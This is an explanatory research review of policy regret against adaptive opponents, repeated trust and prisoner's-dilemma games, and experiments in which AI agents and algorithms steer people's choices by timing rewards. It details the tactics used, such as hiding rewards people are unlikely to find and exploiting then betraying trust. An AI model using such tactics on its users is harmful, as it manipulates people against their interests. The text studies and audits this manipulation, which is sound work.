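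|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 12 | 40 | 8 |
| 2 | 36 | 12 | 40 | 24 |
| 5 | 21.6 | 12 | 40 | 33.6 |

Whatever came before, keeping looks better with blocks of one round, but repaying looks better with blocks of two and clearly better with blocks of five.

If the original algorithm has standard regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the block version, with rewards between 0 and 1, is at most

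$$\tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{mT}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The first term is the original algorithm's regret over T/τ decisions, each of which now counts for τ rounds. The second covers the start of each block, when the person may still be reacting to the previous block. The last term covers any rounds left over at the end. Longer blocks shrink the second term but leave the algorithm with fewer decisions to learn from.

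Suppose R(J) grows like $J^q$, with q between 0 and 1. The best compromise is a block length that grows like $T^{(1-q)/(2-q)}$, and policy regret then grows like $T^{1/(2-q)}$. Good bandit algorithms have q = 1/2, so their regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $T^{1/2}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the blocks would be 100 rounds long and regret would be 10,000 instead of 1,000.

This guarantee is too weak to be useful for short interactions. When Arora and colleagues apply the method to EXP3, a well-known bandit algorithm, the main term of the bound for two actions and m = 1 is about $4.3\,T^{2/3}$. This exceeds T, the largest possible regret, until about round 78. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that blocks will work well in a ten-round trust task, though they still may.

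An agent that knows m can also ignore the first m rounds of each block. In the trust example, every block of keeping then averages exactly 12, and every block of repaying averages exactly 40.

The 2012 paper left open whether the slower rate was necessary. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that it is, up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, the agent incurs an extra loss whenever it changes its action, and the losses from all actions drift up and down together. An agent that keeps choosing the same action can't distinguish the best action's small advantage from this drift. It can learn which action is best only by switching, which adds to its loss.

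If the agent can see the reward every action would have earned in each round, a person's memory can still force the slower rate, although penalties for switching actions no longer do so on their own. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) proves a lower bound on regret of about $T^{2/3}$ for opponents with a memory of one round, even when the agent sees the loss from every current action. In the paper's construction, the main consequence of an action arrives one round late. The agent can see the current loss for each action, but not what would have followed had it acted differently in the previous round.

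Simple blocks are not quite optimal when switching fees are the only link between rounds. Gan (2026) found in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* that the best possible regret grows like $(T/\log T)^{2/3}$. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within blocks and gives more weight to observations just before and after a switch. This works because the losses in this problem don't react to the agent, but with a person who remembers, the rounds just after a switch are the misleading ones.

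### What bounded memory means for a person

If a person has memory m, then after m rounds of the same treatment she behaves as if she had never received any other. She may still remember the earlier rounds, but they no longer affect what she does. Malik and colleagues defend this assumption for recommender systems because people often forget what they have seen. In their model, a user's response to a genre depends on how often that genre appeared in the last m recommendations.

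Some plausible people don't fit because they never fully forget how they were treated. For example, an investor might rely on the average of all past repayments. After 50 rounds of theft, a block of five repayments would barely raise her average, so the algorithm would record the repayments as just a loss.

Looking back only one round doesn't guarantee bounded memory either. Suppose an investor sends 20 units at first, but sends 4 whenever the trustee kept everything in the previous round or she herself sent only 4. If the trustee keeps everything even once, she sends 4 in every later round, because each investment of 4 leads to another. Liu and colleagues prove that players who pass information to themselves in this way can make low regret impossible.

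Their alternative is memory that decays exponentially. If two histories share the same last L rounds, the probability of each choice may differ between them only by a factor that approaches 1 exponentially as L grows. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead allows unlimited memory but requires the opponent's total reaction to the past to grow no faster than √T. An investor who permanently cuts her investments from 20 to 4 would quickly exceed that limit.

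### When low regret of one kind means high regret of the other

In the trust example, the trustee who alternates between winning the investor's trust and betraying it does fairly well on both measures of regret. Doing well on both isn't always possible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) presents a case in which an agent with sublinear regret on either measure must have linear regret on the other.

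The reward in each round depends on the agent's previous two actions. If they were the same, repeating that action gives a reward of 1/2 and switching gives 1. If they were different, every action gives 0. An agent that repeats one action for all T rounds earns about T/2, the most any agent can earn. Its standard regret is also about T/2, because that measure assumes the agent could have switched in every round, earning 1 each time, without affecting its later rewards. An agent that switches every round earns almost nothing, but its standard regret is close to zero because, after the first few rounds, no action would have given a reward.

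The 2018 paper also proves that this conflict disappears when both players follow low-regret algorithms that are stable, meaning the last few rounds barely change what they do next. Our investor is not stable in this sense, because one repayment can raise or lower her next investment fivefold.

### Comparing whole policies, and hidden states

We can replace the fixed action in the benchmark with a fixed policy, which can respond to the state. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) divides the interaction into episodes. In our example, an episode could be one ten-round trust game, with the same investor returning for the next game and remembering how the trustee played.

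Bounded memory is no longer enough here. If the opponent's way of reacting can change between episodes, learning can take exponentially many episodes. Even if it stays the same, the agent may have to try nearly every policy, and with two actions, two states and ten rounds there are 2²⁰ policies, or about a million. Regret of order √T becomes possible if the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies, because the agent can then learn something about other policies from each one it tries.

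*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this to agents that can't see the state directly, like a trustee who sees investments but not trust. The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data so far, picks the policy with the highest value under any of them, and holds it for a stretch of episodes. It discards the first m − 1 episodes of each stretch, while the opponent is still adjusting. The maximum length of a stretch doubles each time, but a stretch ends early if the data contradict the model used to choose the policy. Without this test, the algorithm could keep a badly chosen policy for much of the interaction.

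Policy regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on that rate. This is consistent with the $T^{2/3}$ result, which allowed losses to drift arbitrarily over time. The √T result assumes that the opponent follows a fixed rule, that its response varies smoothly with the agent's policy, and that a few successive observations reveal enough about the hidden state. The planning step may take too much computation to be practical.

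Arora also covers opponents whose memory fades gradually, but the algorithm then needs longer adjustment periods. If the influence of past games shrinks by a tenth with each new game, and there are 1,000 games in all, the algorithm discards 76 games after each change of policy. Few people would play that many trust games with the same partner.

The problem is much easier if each game has a new investor who knows nothing about the earlier games. The trustee can then follow one policy for all ten rounds with one investor, try another policy with the next, and compare the totals. This is an ordinary bandit problem, in which each arm is a whole policy and each pull is a game with a new investor.

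## Steering choices with a fixed supply of rewards

A trustee can repay as much or as little as it likes in any round. Some agents instead have a fixed number of rewards and can steer a person's choices only by deciding when to give each one.

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes a task with a fixed supply of rewards. A person chooses between two options 100 times and tries to collect as many rewards as possible. Before each round, a designer decides whether each option will carry a reward, and each option must carry one in exactly 25 of the 100 rounds. The person sees whether the option she picked had a reward, but not whether the other one did. The designer wants her to pick one option, the target, as often as possible.

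If the supply of rewards weren't fixed, the designer could reward every pick of the target and no pick of the other option. The limit makes the two options equally good overall, since a person who picks the target every time gets 25 rewards, and so does one who never picks it. Dan and Loewenstein compare the designer to someone who runs a weekly seminar, knows which guest lectures will be interesting, and has to spread those over the year so that students keep coming.

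### Why each reward limits later ones

The timing of rewards alone can change what people pick, even in a game of three rounds with one reward on each option. Suppose a person picks at random in the first round. After a rewarded pick, she picks the same option again, and after an unrewarded one, she picks at random. The table shows her chance of picking the target in each round.

| Target pays in | Other option pays in | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Expected target picks |
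|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Round 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 1.75 |
| Round 1 | Round 2 | 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 1.625 |
| Round 1 | Round 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Round 3 | Round 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 1.25 |

With the same two rewards, she picks the target 58% of the time under the first schedule and 42% under the last. A reward in the final round comes too late to affect any pick, so that round is the best place for the reward on the other option. But in the full task the designer must place 25 such rewards, and only one can go in the final round.

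To plan the whole session, the agent has to keep track of its remaining supply as well as the person's memory x. Suppose n rounds are left, with k rewards still to place on the target and m on the other option. Let i and j be 1 if the agent places a reward on the target or the other option in this round, and 0 if it doesn't. If p(x) is the chance that the person picks the target now, the most target picks the agent can expect is

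$$V_n(x,k,m) = p(x) + \max_{i,j} \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,i,j)\, V_{n-1}(x',\,k-i,\,m-j).$$

The agent can't place more rewards than it has, and it can't save more than it can place in the remaining rounds. The term p(x) is outside the maximum because the person chooses before she finds out which choices are rewarded. The agent's action therefore doesn't affect its own reward in the same round, so a myopic agent would have no reason to prefer one placement to another.

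The equation also shows why the agent should hide the unwanted rewards, and when. A person who picks the target with probability q finds a reward on the other option with probability 1 − q. If the agent places all 25 of these rewards in rounds where q is 0.6, she finds 10 of them on average. In rounds where q is 0.9, she finds 2.5. The agent should therefore build up a preference for the target first, then place the other rewards in rounds when she is unlikely to find them.

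Waiting too long makes the person harder to steer, though. If all 25 rewards are left when 25 rounds remain, the other option gives a reward in every one of those rounds, and a person who tries it once has good reason to keep choosing it.

### Fixed and adaptive schedules

A fixed schedule sets every reward before the session starts. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ such schedules, so nobody can test them all on people. A designer can follow a rule of thumb, such as putting all the target's rewards first and all the others last, or search for a good schedule using a mathematical model of how people choose. Dan and Loewenstein call the second approach "choice engineering".

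An adaptive schedule sets each round's rewards based on the person's earlier picks. Suppose that in round 40, half of all people would pick the target with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. If a fixed schedule puts a reward on the non-target option in that round, 30% of people will find it. An adaptive schedule can put the reward there only for the 0.9 group, of whom 10% will find it, and save it for a better round for everyone else.

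Dan and Loewenstein tried both types on a simulated person, a Q-learner. A Q-learner estimates from experience how rewarding each option is and more often picks the one with the higher estimate. They also designed schedules for CATIE, a different model of human choice, and tested those on the Q-learner.

| How the schedule was designed | Fixed: target picks | Adaptive: target picks |
|---|---|---|
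| Rule of thumb | 55% | not tested |
| For a Q-learner | 64% | 70% |
| For CATIE, the wrong model here | 53% | 52% |

With the right model, the best adaptive schedule can't do worse than the best fixed one, because the adaptive schedules include every fixed one. In the simulation, the adaptive schedule gained six points. With the wrong model, reacting to the Q-learner's choices gained nothing, and both schedules did slightly worse than the rule of thumb.

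### Training an agent on a stand-in for the person

No one knows the exact rule people use to choose, so Dezfouli and colleagues trained their agent on the learner model. In *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019), Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues had already used networks like the learner model to study people with depression.

1. They fitted the learner model to the picks of 484 people, from data that Dan and Loewenstein had published. Fitting means adjusting the network until it gives high probabilities to the picks that people actually made. Nobody had trained an agent to steer these people.
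2. They froze the learner model and trained a reinforcement-learning agent against it. In each round the agent chose one of four placements (a reward on the target, on the other option, on both or on neither), and it earned a reward whenever the learner model picked the target.
3. They put the trained agent in charge of the task for new people. The learner model no longer made any picks and only kept x up to date for the agent.

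The researchers used a stand-in because the second step would be far too slow with live people. They trained 18 versions of the agent for up to 900,000 iterations each and checked them in batches of 2,000 simulated sessions. To keep the supply fixed, an option stopped giving rewards once the agent had placed 25 on it, and if the agent had held too many back, the option gave a reward in every remaining round.

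The 157 people who played against the trained agent picked the target 70% of the time. Both options had equal rewards, so 50% is the natural baseline, but even a fixed reward schedule can beat it. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test a fixed schedule, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the 20-point gain came from reacting to each person.

The agent reached 76.4% against the learner model. The paper suggests that the result with real people may have differed because the people who supplied the training data were unlike those who faced the agent. The selection procedure could also explain some of the gap. The researchers kept the version that did best against the learner model, and that version may partly exploit the model's mistakes, which real people don't share.

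### What the agent learned to do

In simulated sessions against the human learner model, the agent first rewards the target round after round. Once the learner model has settled on the target, the agent uses up rewards on the other option, where the learner model doesn't see them. It also rewards the target only occasionally, which saves rewards for later and barely weakens the preference. If the learner model starts choosing the other option, the agent briefly rewards the target more often to bring it back.

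In one simulated session, the agent used a subtler tactic. The learner model tended to try the other option, find nothing, and return to the target in the next round. The agent placed a reward on the other option right after each of these failed visits, when the learner model was least likely to choose it again. A fixed schedule couldn't do this, because the right timing depends on when the failed visits happen.

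Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an agent against Q-learners, using the same settings as Dan and Loewenstein. The agent steered them to the target 73.4% of the time, without information about what kind of learner it was facing. In the first half of the session, it gave only a few rewards on the target and none on the other option, which kept the chance of a target pick at 70–80%. Towards the end, it used up the other option's rewards while rewarding the target more often to cancel their effect.

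The researchers then swapped the two agents. Both swaps were simulations, with learner models in place of real Q-learners and real people.

| Agent trained against | Tested on the human learner model | Tested on the Q-learner model |
|---|---|---|
| Humans (learner model) | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Q-learners (learner model) | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Each agent lost most of its advantage over 50%. Both could still see every pick and adjust to it, but this helped little because they predicted the next pick from the habits of a different learner. The human-trained agent did about as well against Q-learners as Dan and Loewenstein's rule of thumb, which needs no training and no information about the person.

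The swap doesn't show how accurate a model has to be. A Q-learner and a network fitted to human data differ greatly, and most designers' modeling errors would be smaller than that difference. We know only that the learner model was accurate enough for the agent to reach 70% with real people.

### Steering without feedback

In the go/no-go task, the agent never saw how the person responded. It had 35 rare shapes to place over 350 rounds and aimed to cause as many mistakes as possible, including failures to press the key for a common shape.

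Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to data from 770 people who saw the rare shapes at random times, then trained the agent against that model. When the agent chose the timing, 139 new people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the timing was random. That is a 23% increase, but only about two extra errors in 350 rounds. The researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, which would also rule out anyone the agent had pushed to that many.

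The agent placed more of the rare shapes late in the task, when people are more likely to press the key by mistake. It still spread them out, because a run of rare shapes makes people alert. An agent can work out this compromise from average behaviour, but from that alone it can't detect when a particular person has tired early or is unusually alert, and adjust its timing.

### The choice engineering competition

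Dan and Loewenstein's 2019 article also invited researchers to compete at steering real people in the two-option task. Entrants could submit a fixed schedule, an adaptive program or both. Each participant faced one entry, and the organisers assigned more participants to the entries that were doing well. In all, 3,521 people took part.

The winner was an adaptive program called RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that RaCaS got people to pick the target 69.8% of the time. This figure combines two nearly identical versions of the program, which scored 70.4% and 69.2% and had 262 participants in total.

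*Behind RaCaS*, the team's account, reports about 64% for the team's best entry in the fixed-schedule track, which did not differ significantly from the winner. The confidence intervals in the 2025 paper put the two versions of RaCaS 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 points ahead of the best fixed schedule. These figures are consistent if the best fixed schedule reached roughly 65%.

RaCaS gives people a pattern to find. The idea was a hunch that came from testing fixed schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic. At first, every second pick of the target earns a reward. The gap then grows in stages until only every fifth pick is rewarded, and shortens again after round 60. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only when she commits to the target again. After ten unrewarded picks in a row, the program switches to an easier pattern to draw her back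 to the target.

Most rewards on the other option arrive in the same rounds as rewards on the target. In those rounds, a person who has spotted the pattern expects the target to give a reward and doesn't want to try the other option. Any remaining rewards on the other option come at the end.

RaCaS's lead over fixed schedules is about the same as the six-point difference in the Q-learner simulation. But the simulation compared two schedules designed for the same model, whereas RaCaS was also based on a different idea, so we can't attribute its whole lead to reacting to people's choices. The effects of the two are hard to separate, because a fixed schedule can place rewards on the target at regular intervals but can't restart the pattern whenever a particular person comes back.

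It is also unclear why the pattern works. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest that people value regularity for its own sake, but they acknowledge that a feeling of control or a dislike of risk could also explain the result. Ordinary learning from rewards probably contributes. By rough calculation from the paper's averages, people found 19 of the 25 rewards on the target and 6 of the 25 on the other option. The target therefore rewarded about 27% of their picks and the other option about 21%, although each held a reward in exactly a quarter of the rounds. A person who chose the option that had rewarded a larger share of their picks would have favoured the target.

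The organisers drew a different lesson from the competition in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), which concludes that schedules built on quantitative models steer people better than qualitative principles do. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule used CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, such as following trends and repeating earlier choices. That ranking must concern fixed schedules, because RaCaS beat every entry in both tracks without relying on a mathematical model.

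In the 2019 simulation, the schedules designed for CATIE were the worst at steering a Q-learner, but with real people, a CATIE schedule beat the ones designed for Q-learners. This agrees with the results from swapping agents in simulation, with live participants now in place of one of the agents. People don't choose the way Q-learners do, so a designer who assumes they do will steer them less well.

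Dezfouli and colleagues' agent was trained against a network fitted to 484 people, while RaCaS follows a few handwritten rules, yet both reached about 70% in the same task. The comparison is loose because they faced different groups of people, but it suggests that a good guess about human habits can work as well as a large amount of training, at least in a task this simple.

### What the steering cost people

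People steered by RaCaS earned about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have earned by picking at random. Those who split their picks fairly evenly, with 40–60% on the target, earned 28, while the others earned 24.6. Each reward was worth one cent, so a strong preference cost a person three or four cents.

Participants in both the competition and the study by Dezfouli and colleagues received a flat 40 cents plus their winnings. The stakes were so small that they had little reason to keep checking the other option. Larger rewards might make people explore more and find what the agent has hidden. They might also make people look harder for patterns, which would help a program like RaCaS.

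The participants all came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and may have wanted to finish quickly. A session lasted only 100 picks, or 350 rounds in the go/no-go task, and neither study tested whether the effect lasted beyond the session. The agent also had unusual control, since the person had no other source of rewards and no one to ask for advice.

RaCaS controlled the rewards in every round, which may explain why its effect was so much larger than that of nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that leave the options and their rewards the same. RaCaS moved the average person 1.16 standard deviations away from an even split. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier research that put the average effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

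### Who is susceptible

People varied widely around these averages. For RaCaS, an average of 69.8% and an effect of 1.16 standard deviations imply a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. Some people almost always chose the target, and others were barely affected.

George and colleagues used their four-number networks to study these differences in 2026. Their method, which resembles the one in Ji-An, Benna and Mattar's *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), expresses a person's preference as a logit, the logarithm of the odds that she picks one option over the other. A logit of 0 means that she is indifferent. Each kind of event, such as an unrewarded pick of the left option, moves the logit up or down by an amount that depends on its current value. A fixed point is a value that the event leaves unchanged. If the fixed point is stable, repeating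 the event moves her preference towards it.

In a two-option task, George and colleagues compared people's fixed points with and without an agent steering them. For unrewarded picks of one option, the agent moved the fixed point from −0.24 to +1.11, which is a change from 44% to 75% for the same option on the probability scale. Such picks therefore went from drawing people slightly towards one side to drawing them strongly towards the other. They found no significant change in the fixed points for rewarded picks. This fits the tactics described above, since an agent with 25 rewards to spread over 100 rounds needs people to stay with the target through many unrewarded picks.

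They also report a large shift in a go/no-go task, where the fixed point for rare shapes moved from −2.81 to +1.32. This shift need not change behaviour much, because a fixed point describes where a long run of the same event would lead, and rare shapes seldom come in long runs.

George and colleagues conclude that the agent reshapes how people's preferences develop, rather than influencing one choice at a time. The experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues gives reason for caution. Their learner model was frozen, so its rule for responding to rewards could not change, yet the agent still steered it to the target 76.4% of the time. A steered person also experiences a different series of events from an unsteered one, so a small network fitted to her choices could look different even if her underlying rule had stayed the same.

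In the analysis, the fixed points people started with also predicted how susceptible they were, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36% of people resisted the steering, and they had been close to indifferent at the start. If susceptibility here means the change from a person's starting level, measurement error could produce part of this correlation. Someone whose starting level is measured too high will seem to fall afterwards, and someone whose level is measured too low will seem to rise. In the extreme case, where the two measurements vary equally and are uncorrelated, the correlation between the starting level and the change would be about −0.71.

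George and colleagues propose using the method to check real systems. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's record of choices and raise an alarm if the fixed point for unrewarded picks moved outside its normal range. The main obstacle is the amount of data this takes. Ji-An and colleagues needed 500 to 3,000 choices per animal before their networks predicted better than simpler models. Their human subjects had made only 150 to 200 choices each, so the researchers first trained a large network on everyone's data and then used it to train a small one for each person. An auditor with a single session of 100 picks would have to rely even more on other people's data.

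## Why cooperation is withheld in the last round

A repayment in the final round of the trust task comes too late to influence the person, as does a reward in the final round of the two-square task. The repayment also costs the trustee money, so a trustee who repays only to attract later investments will keep everything.

How much the investor trusts the trustee and how long they have played make no difference. The end effect applies only to actions that require a sacrifice now and bring a benefit only through later behaviour. A shop about to close for good has no reason to sell at a loss to win a customer back, but it will still make a profitable sale.

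### How far back withholding can spread

The wary-or-trusting investor bases each investment only on the last repayment, so the trustee cheats her once, in round 10. If she knew that the game ended there and always sent 4 units in round 10, whatever had happened before, the trustee's choice in round 9 would not affect her next investment. The trustee would then keep all 60 units in round 9, and the trustee's total would fall from 388 to 360 (8 in the first round, 40 in each of the next seven, then 60 and 12).

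Her caution doesn't help. She loses 20 units in round 9 instead of round 10, then also loses the 4 units she sends in round 10. If she is cautious for more rounds, the theft happens even earlier.

| Final rounds in which she always sends 4 | Trustee first keeps everything in | Trustee earns | Investor earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Round 10 | 388 | 180 |
| 1 | Round 9 | 360 | 176 |
| 2 | Round 8 | 332 | 172 |
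| 8 | Round 2 | 164 | 148 |
| 9 | Round 1 | 120 | 160 |

An investor who thinks it through would send nothing in any round where she expects no repayment. A selfish trustee will return nothing in round 10, so the investor sends nothing in that round. Both players know this in round 9, when a repayment can't change what she will send in round 10. The trustee therefore won't repay in round 9, and the investor sends nothing then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The investor ends up with her 200 units and the trustee with none, although together they could have earned 600.

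This is backward induction, the method used for the earlier tables, but now both players use it. Game theorists call the result unravelling. It requires both players to know which round is last and to care only about their own money. Each must also know that the other reasons this way, know that the other knows it, and so on. The single-round game must also have only one Nash equilibrium, which is an outcome where neither player could gain by changing only their own choice.

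### The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most research on unravelling uses the prisoner's dilemma. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the last round, defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 point more if the other defects. In a ten-round game, both players therefore defect in round 10 whatever happened earlier. Cooperating in round 9 can't change that, so they defect in round 9 too, and the same reasoning extends back to round 1. Each player earns 10 points in total, instead of the 30 they would both get by always cooperating.

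Unravelling can also happen one step at a time. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until a chosen round and defects from then on, or sooner if the partner defects. The best reply to a threshold strategy is to start defecting one round before the partner plans to. If the partner plans to defect from round 10, a player who does the same earns 28 points, while one who defects from round 9 earns 30. If both players defect from round 9, each earns 26.

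### The chain store paradox

Unravelling undermines threats as well as favours. The economist Reinhard Selten showed this in 1978 using the example of a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to enter the market. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 and the competitor earns 1. If the competitor enters, the chain can either share the market, so that each earns 2, or start a price war, so that each earns 0.

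A price war costs the chain 2 and is worthwhile only if it deters later competitors, since the chain earns an extra 3 for each one that stays out. In the twentieth and last town there is nobody left to deter, so the competitor enters and the chain shares the market. The nineteenth competitor can work this out, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all twenty competitors enter and the chain earns 40 in total.

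Suppose the chain threatens a price war in the first 17 towns and plans to share the last three. If the first 17 competitors believe the threat and stay out, the chain earns 91. If ten of them enter and it fights every one, it still earns 41. The paradox is that the argument for sharing looks sound, yet a chain that ignores it seems likely to do better. Selten answered that people rely on routine and on imagining how events might unfold, as well as on reasoning, and that deterrence is sensible by those first two standards.

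### An uncertain end

Backward induction needs a known last round to start from. Suppose instead that each round of the trust example is followed by another with probability γ. A trustee who cheats a trusting investor gains 20 units now. In the next round, repairing the investor's trust earns the trustee 8 units instead of the 40 that steady repayment would have earned, a loss of 32. Steady repayment is therefore best if 32γ is at least 20, that is, if γ is at least 0.625.

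With γ = 0.625, the interaction lasts fewer than three rounds on average, yet the trustee repays every time. A trustee who knows there will be exactly ten rounds cheats at the end. If γ is between 1/12 and 0.625, the trustee does best by winning the investor's trust and betraying it in alternate rounds. Below 1/12, repaying is never worthwhile.

A known upper limit on the number of rounds brings the problem back. If both players know that the game can't continue past round 100, selfish players can reason back from that round. An uncertain end also makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the investor never sends anything and the trustee would never repay, neither gains by changing strategy alone, however long the game may last.

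### Doubt about the other player

Players can also cooperate in a game with a known end if they aren't sure that they are both selfish. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that uncertainty about a player's options, motives or behaviour can explain the cooperation that experimenters observe.

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma above, suppose your partner either cooperates until you defect, with probability p, or always defects. If you cooperate until your partner defects, you earn 30 points against the cooperative partner and 9 against the defector. If you always defect, you earn 14 against the cooperative partner and 10 against the defector. Cooperating risks 1 point to gain 16, so it is the better of these two plans if p is above 1/17, or about 6%.

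Two selfish players can cooperate for much of the game, as long as neither is certain that the other is selfish. Each has a reason to imitate a cooperative player, because a single defection would reveal that they are selfish and end the cooperation. The imitation becomes less valuable as the rounds run out, so they still defect near the end.

The same idea can resolve the chain store paradox. If competitors think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, a fight in an early town makes that seem more likely. A competitor earns 1 by staying out, 2 by entering if the chain doesn't fight, and 0 by entering if it does, so it stays out once it thinks a fight is more likely than not.

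### When the last round can go well or badly

Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed in 1985 that players who know which round is last can still cooperate in earlier rounds if the single-round game has several equilibria. They can agree to play a good equilibrium in the last round if both have cooperated until then, and a bad one otherwise.

For example, we can add a third option to the prisoner's dilemma, fighting, which makes both players lose 2 points if either chooses it. If both fight, neither can avoid the loss by changing alone, so mutual fighting is an equilibrium, as is mutual defection. The players agree to cooperate in round 9 and defect in round 10, but to fight in round 10 if anyone defected in round 9. A player who defects in round 9 gains 2 points but then loses 3, getting −2 instead of 1 in round 10. Both therefore cooperate in round 9 but still defect in round 10.

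Such an agreement is weak because, after an early defection, both players would rather not carry out the threatened fight. The trust task with two selfish players has only one equilibrium outcome, so there is no second one to use as a threat.

### Limited foresight

Real players may not reason all the way back from round 10. In Hula and colleagues' model of the trust task, players plan at most seven rounds ahead and reason only a few levels deep about each other's thinking. An investor who plans two rounds ahead doesn't consider the end of the game until round 8, so it can't affect her earlier choices.

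Limited foresight also makes it harder for a trustee to exploit trust. In simulations, trustees who planned two rounds ahead took too much too soon and built much less trust than those who planned seven ahead. In our example, looking one round ahead was enough because a single repayment restored full trust. In the model of Hula and colleagues, the investor changes her mind gradually, so generosity takes longer to benefit the trustee.

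Far-sighted trustees often began by returning more than a fair share, then became greedy once investments were high. The simplest investors kept believing in the trustee's good character almost to the end. Those who considered what the trustee thought of them cut their investments soon after the greed began. But a trustee who planned seven rounds ahead still exploited these investors for almost the whole game if they planned only two rounds ahead.

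Far-sighted investors reduced their offers in the later rounds, even to trustees who strongly disliked unequal outcomes, because they couldn't rule out that the trustee was more selfish. Hula and colleagues use this to explain the same decline in real games.

### Guilt

In the model of Hula and colleagues, the guilt that can make a short-sighted trustee repay also works in the last round. The trustee's satisfaction with a round is

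$$r = \chi_T - \alpha \max(\chi_T - \chi_I,\, 0),$$

where $\chi_T$ and $\chi_I$ are the earnings of the trustee and the investor, and α is the strength of the guilt. The researchers use three values of α, which are 0, 0.4 and 1.

When the trustee is ahead, returning one unit costs one unit and narrows the gap by two, so r changes by 2α − 1. Repaying is therefore worthwhile even in the last round if α is above one half. A trustee with α = 0.4 maximizes r in round 10 by keeping everything, but each unit returned lowers r by only 0.2. Because choices in the model are somewhat random, this trustee is more likely to return something than one who feels no guilt.

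Hula and colleagues chose this formula partly because many human trustees still split the money evenly in round 10, when they have nothing more to gain. They don't claim that guilt is the only explanation, and habit could produce the same repayment. Because such trustees exist, investors can reasonably doubt that everyone is selfish, and selfish trustees can take advantage of that doubt by imitating the trustees who share.

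### What people do as they gain experience

In the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Embrey and colleagues, New York University students played 20 or 30 games, with a new random partner each time. Each game lasted four rounds in some sessions and eight in others, and the students knew the length beforehand. In each round, both players got 51 if they both cooperated and 39 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 63 and the other player 22 in the "easy" version. In the "difficult" version, these payoffs were 87 and 5, so players gained more by defecting against a cooperator and lost more by cooperating with a defector.

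The second column below repeats the calculation that gave 1/17 earlier. It shows how confident a player must be that the partner will cooperate until someone defects, in order to expect a better result from doing the same than from always defecting.

| Game | Belief needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 1–15 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
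|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1% | 19.5% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0% | 45.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7% | 88.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |

Experienced players almost never cooperated in the last round of any version of the game. But in the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation rose to 88%, although backward induction predicts none.

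Longer games seem to increase cooperation mainly because they raise the value of successful cooperation, rather than because people find it hard to reason back through so many rounds. The games in the two middle rows require the same belief, though one is twice as long as the other. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them.

Cooperation did unravel, but slowly. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs who got past the first round, the most common round for cooperation to break down became earlier by about one round every ten games. The average round of the first defection hardly changed, because people were also learning not to defect at random early on. The share of play that fitted a threshold strategy rose from 60% in people's first games to 85% in their last.

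Embrey and colleagues use these opposing trends to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether experience makes people defect sooner. They reanalysed five of those studies, with 340 participants, and found the same move towards threshold strategies.

They then fitted a learning model to each student and simulated up to 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still above 80% after long experience. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10%. Cooperation among simulated students from the easy eight-round game also fell below 10%, in fewer than 50 games, when they faced the difficult payoffs. Removing the most cooperative students sped up the unravelling only a little. The payoffs mattered more than having unusually cooperative people in the group.

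Many trustees split evenly in round 10, while last-round cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was only 3–4%. One likely reason is inexperience. Participants in the trust task usually play only once, and in the older studies with eight or ten rounds, 14–37% of people cooperated in the last round of their first game. The order of moves may also matter, because a trustee already knows that the investor has been generous, while a player in the prisoner's dilemma has to choose without knowing what the partner will do in that round.

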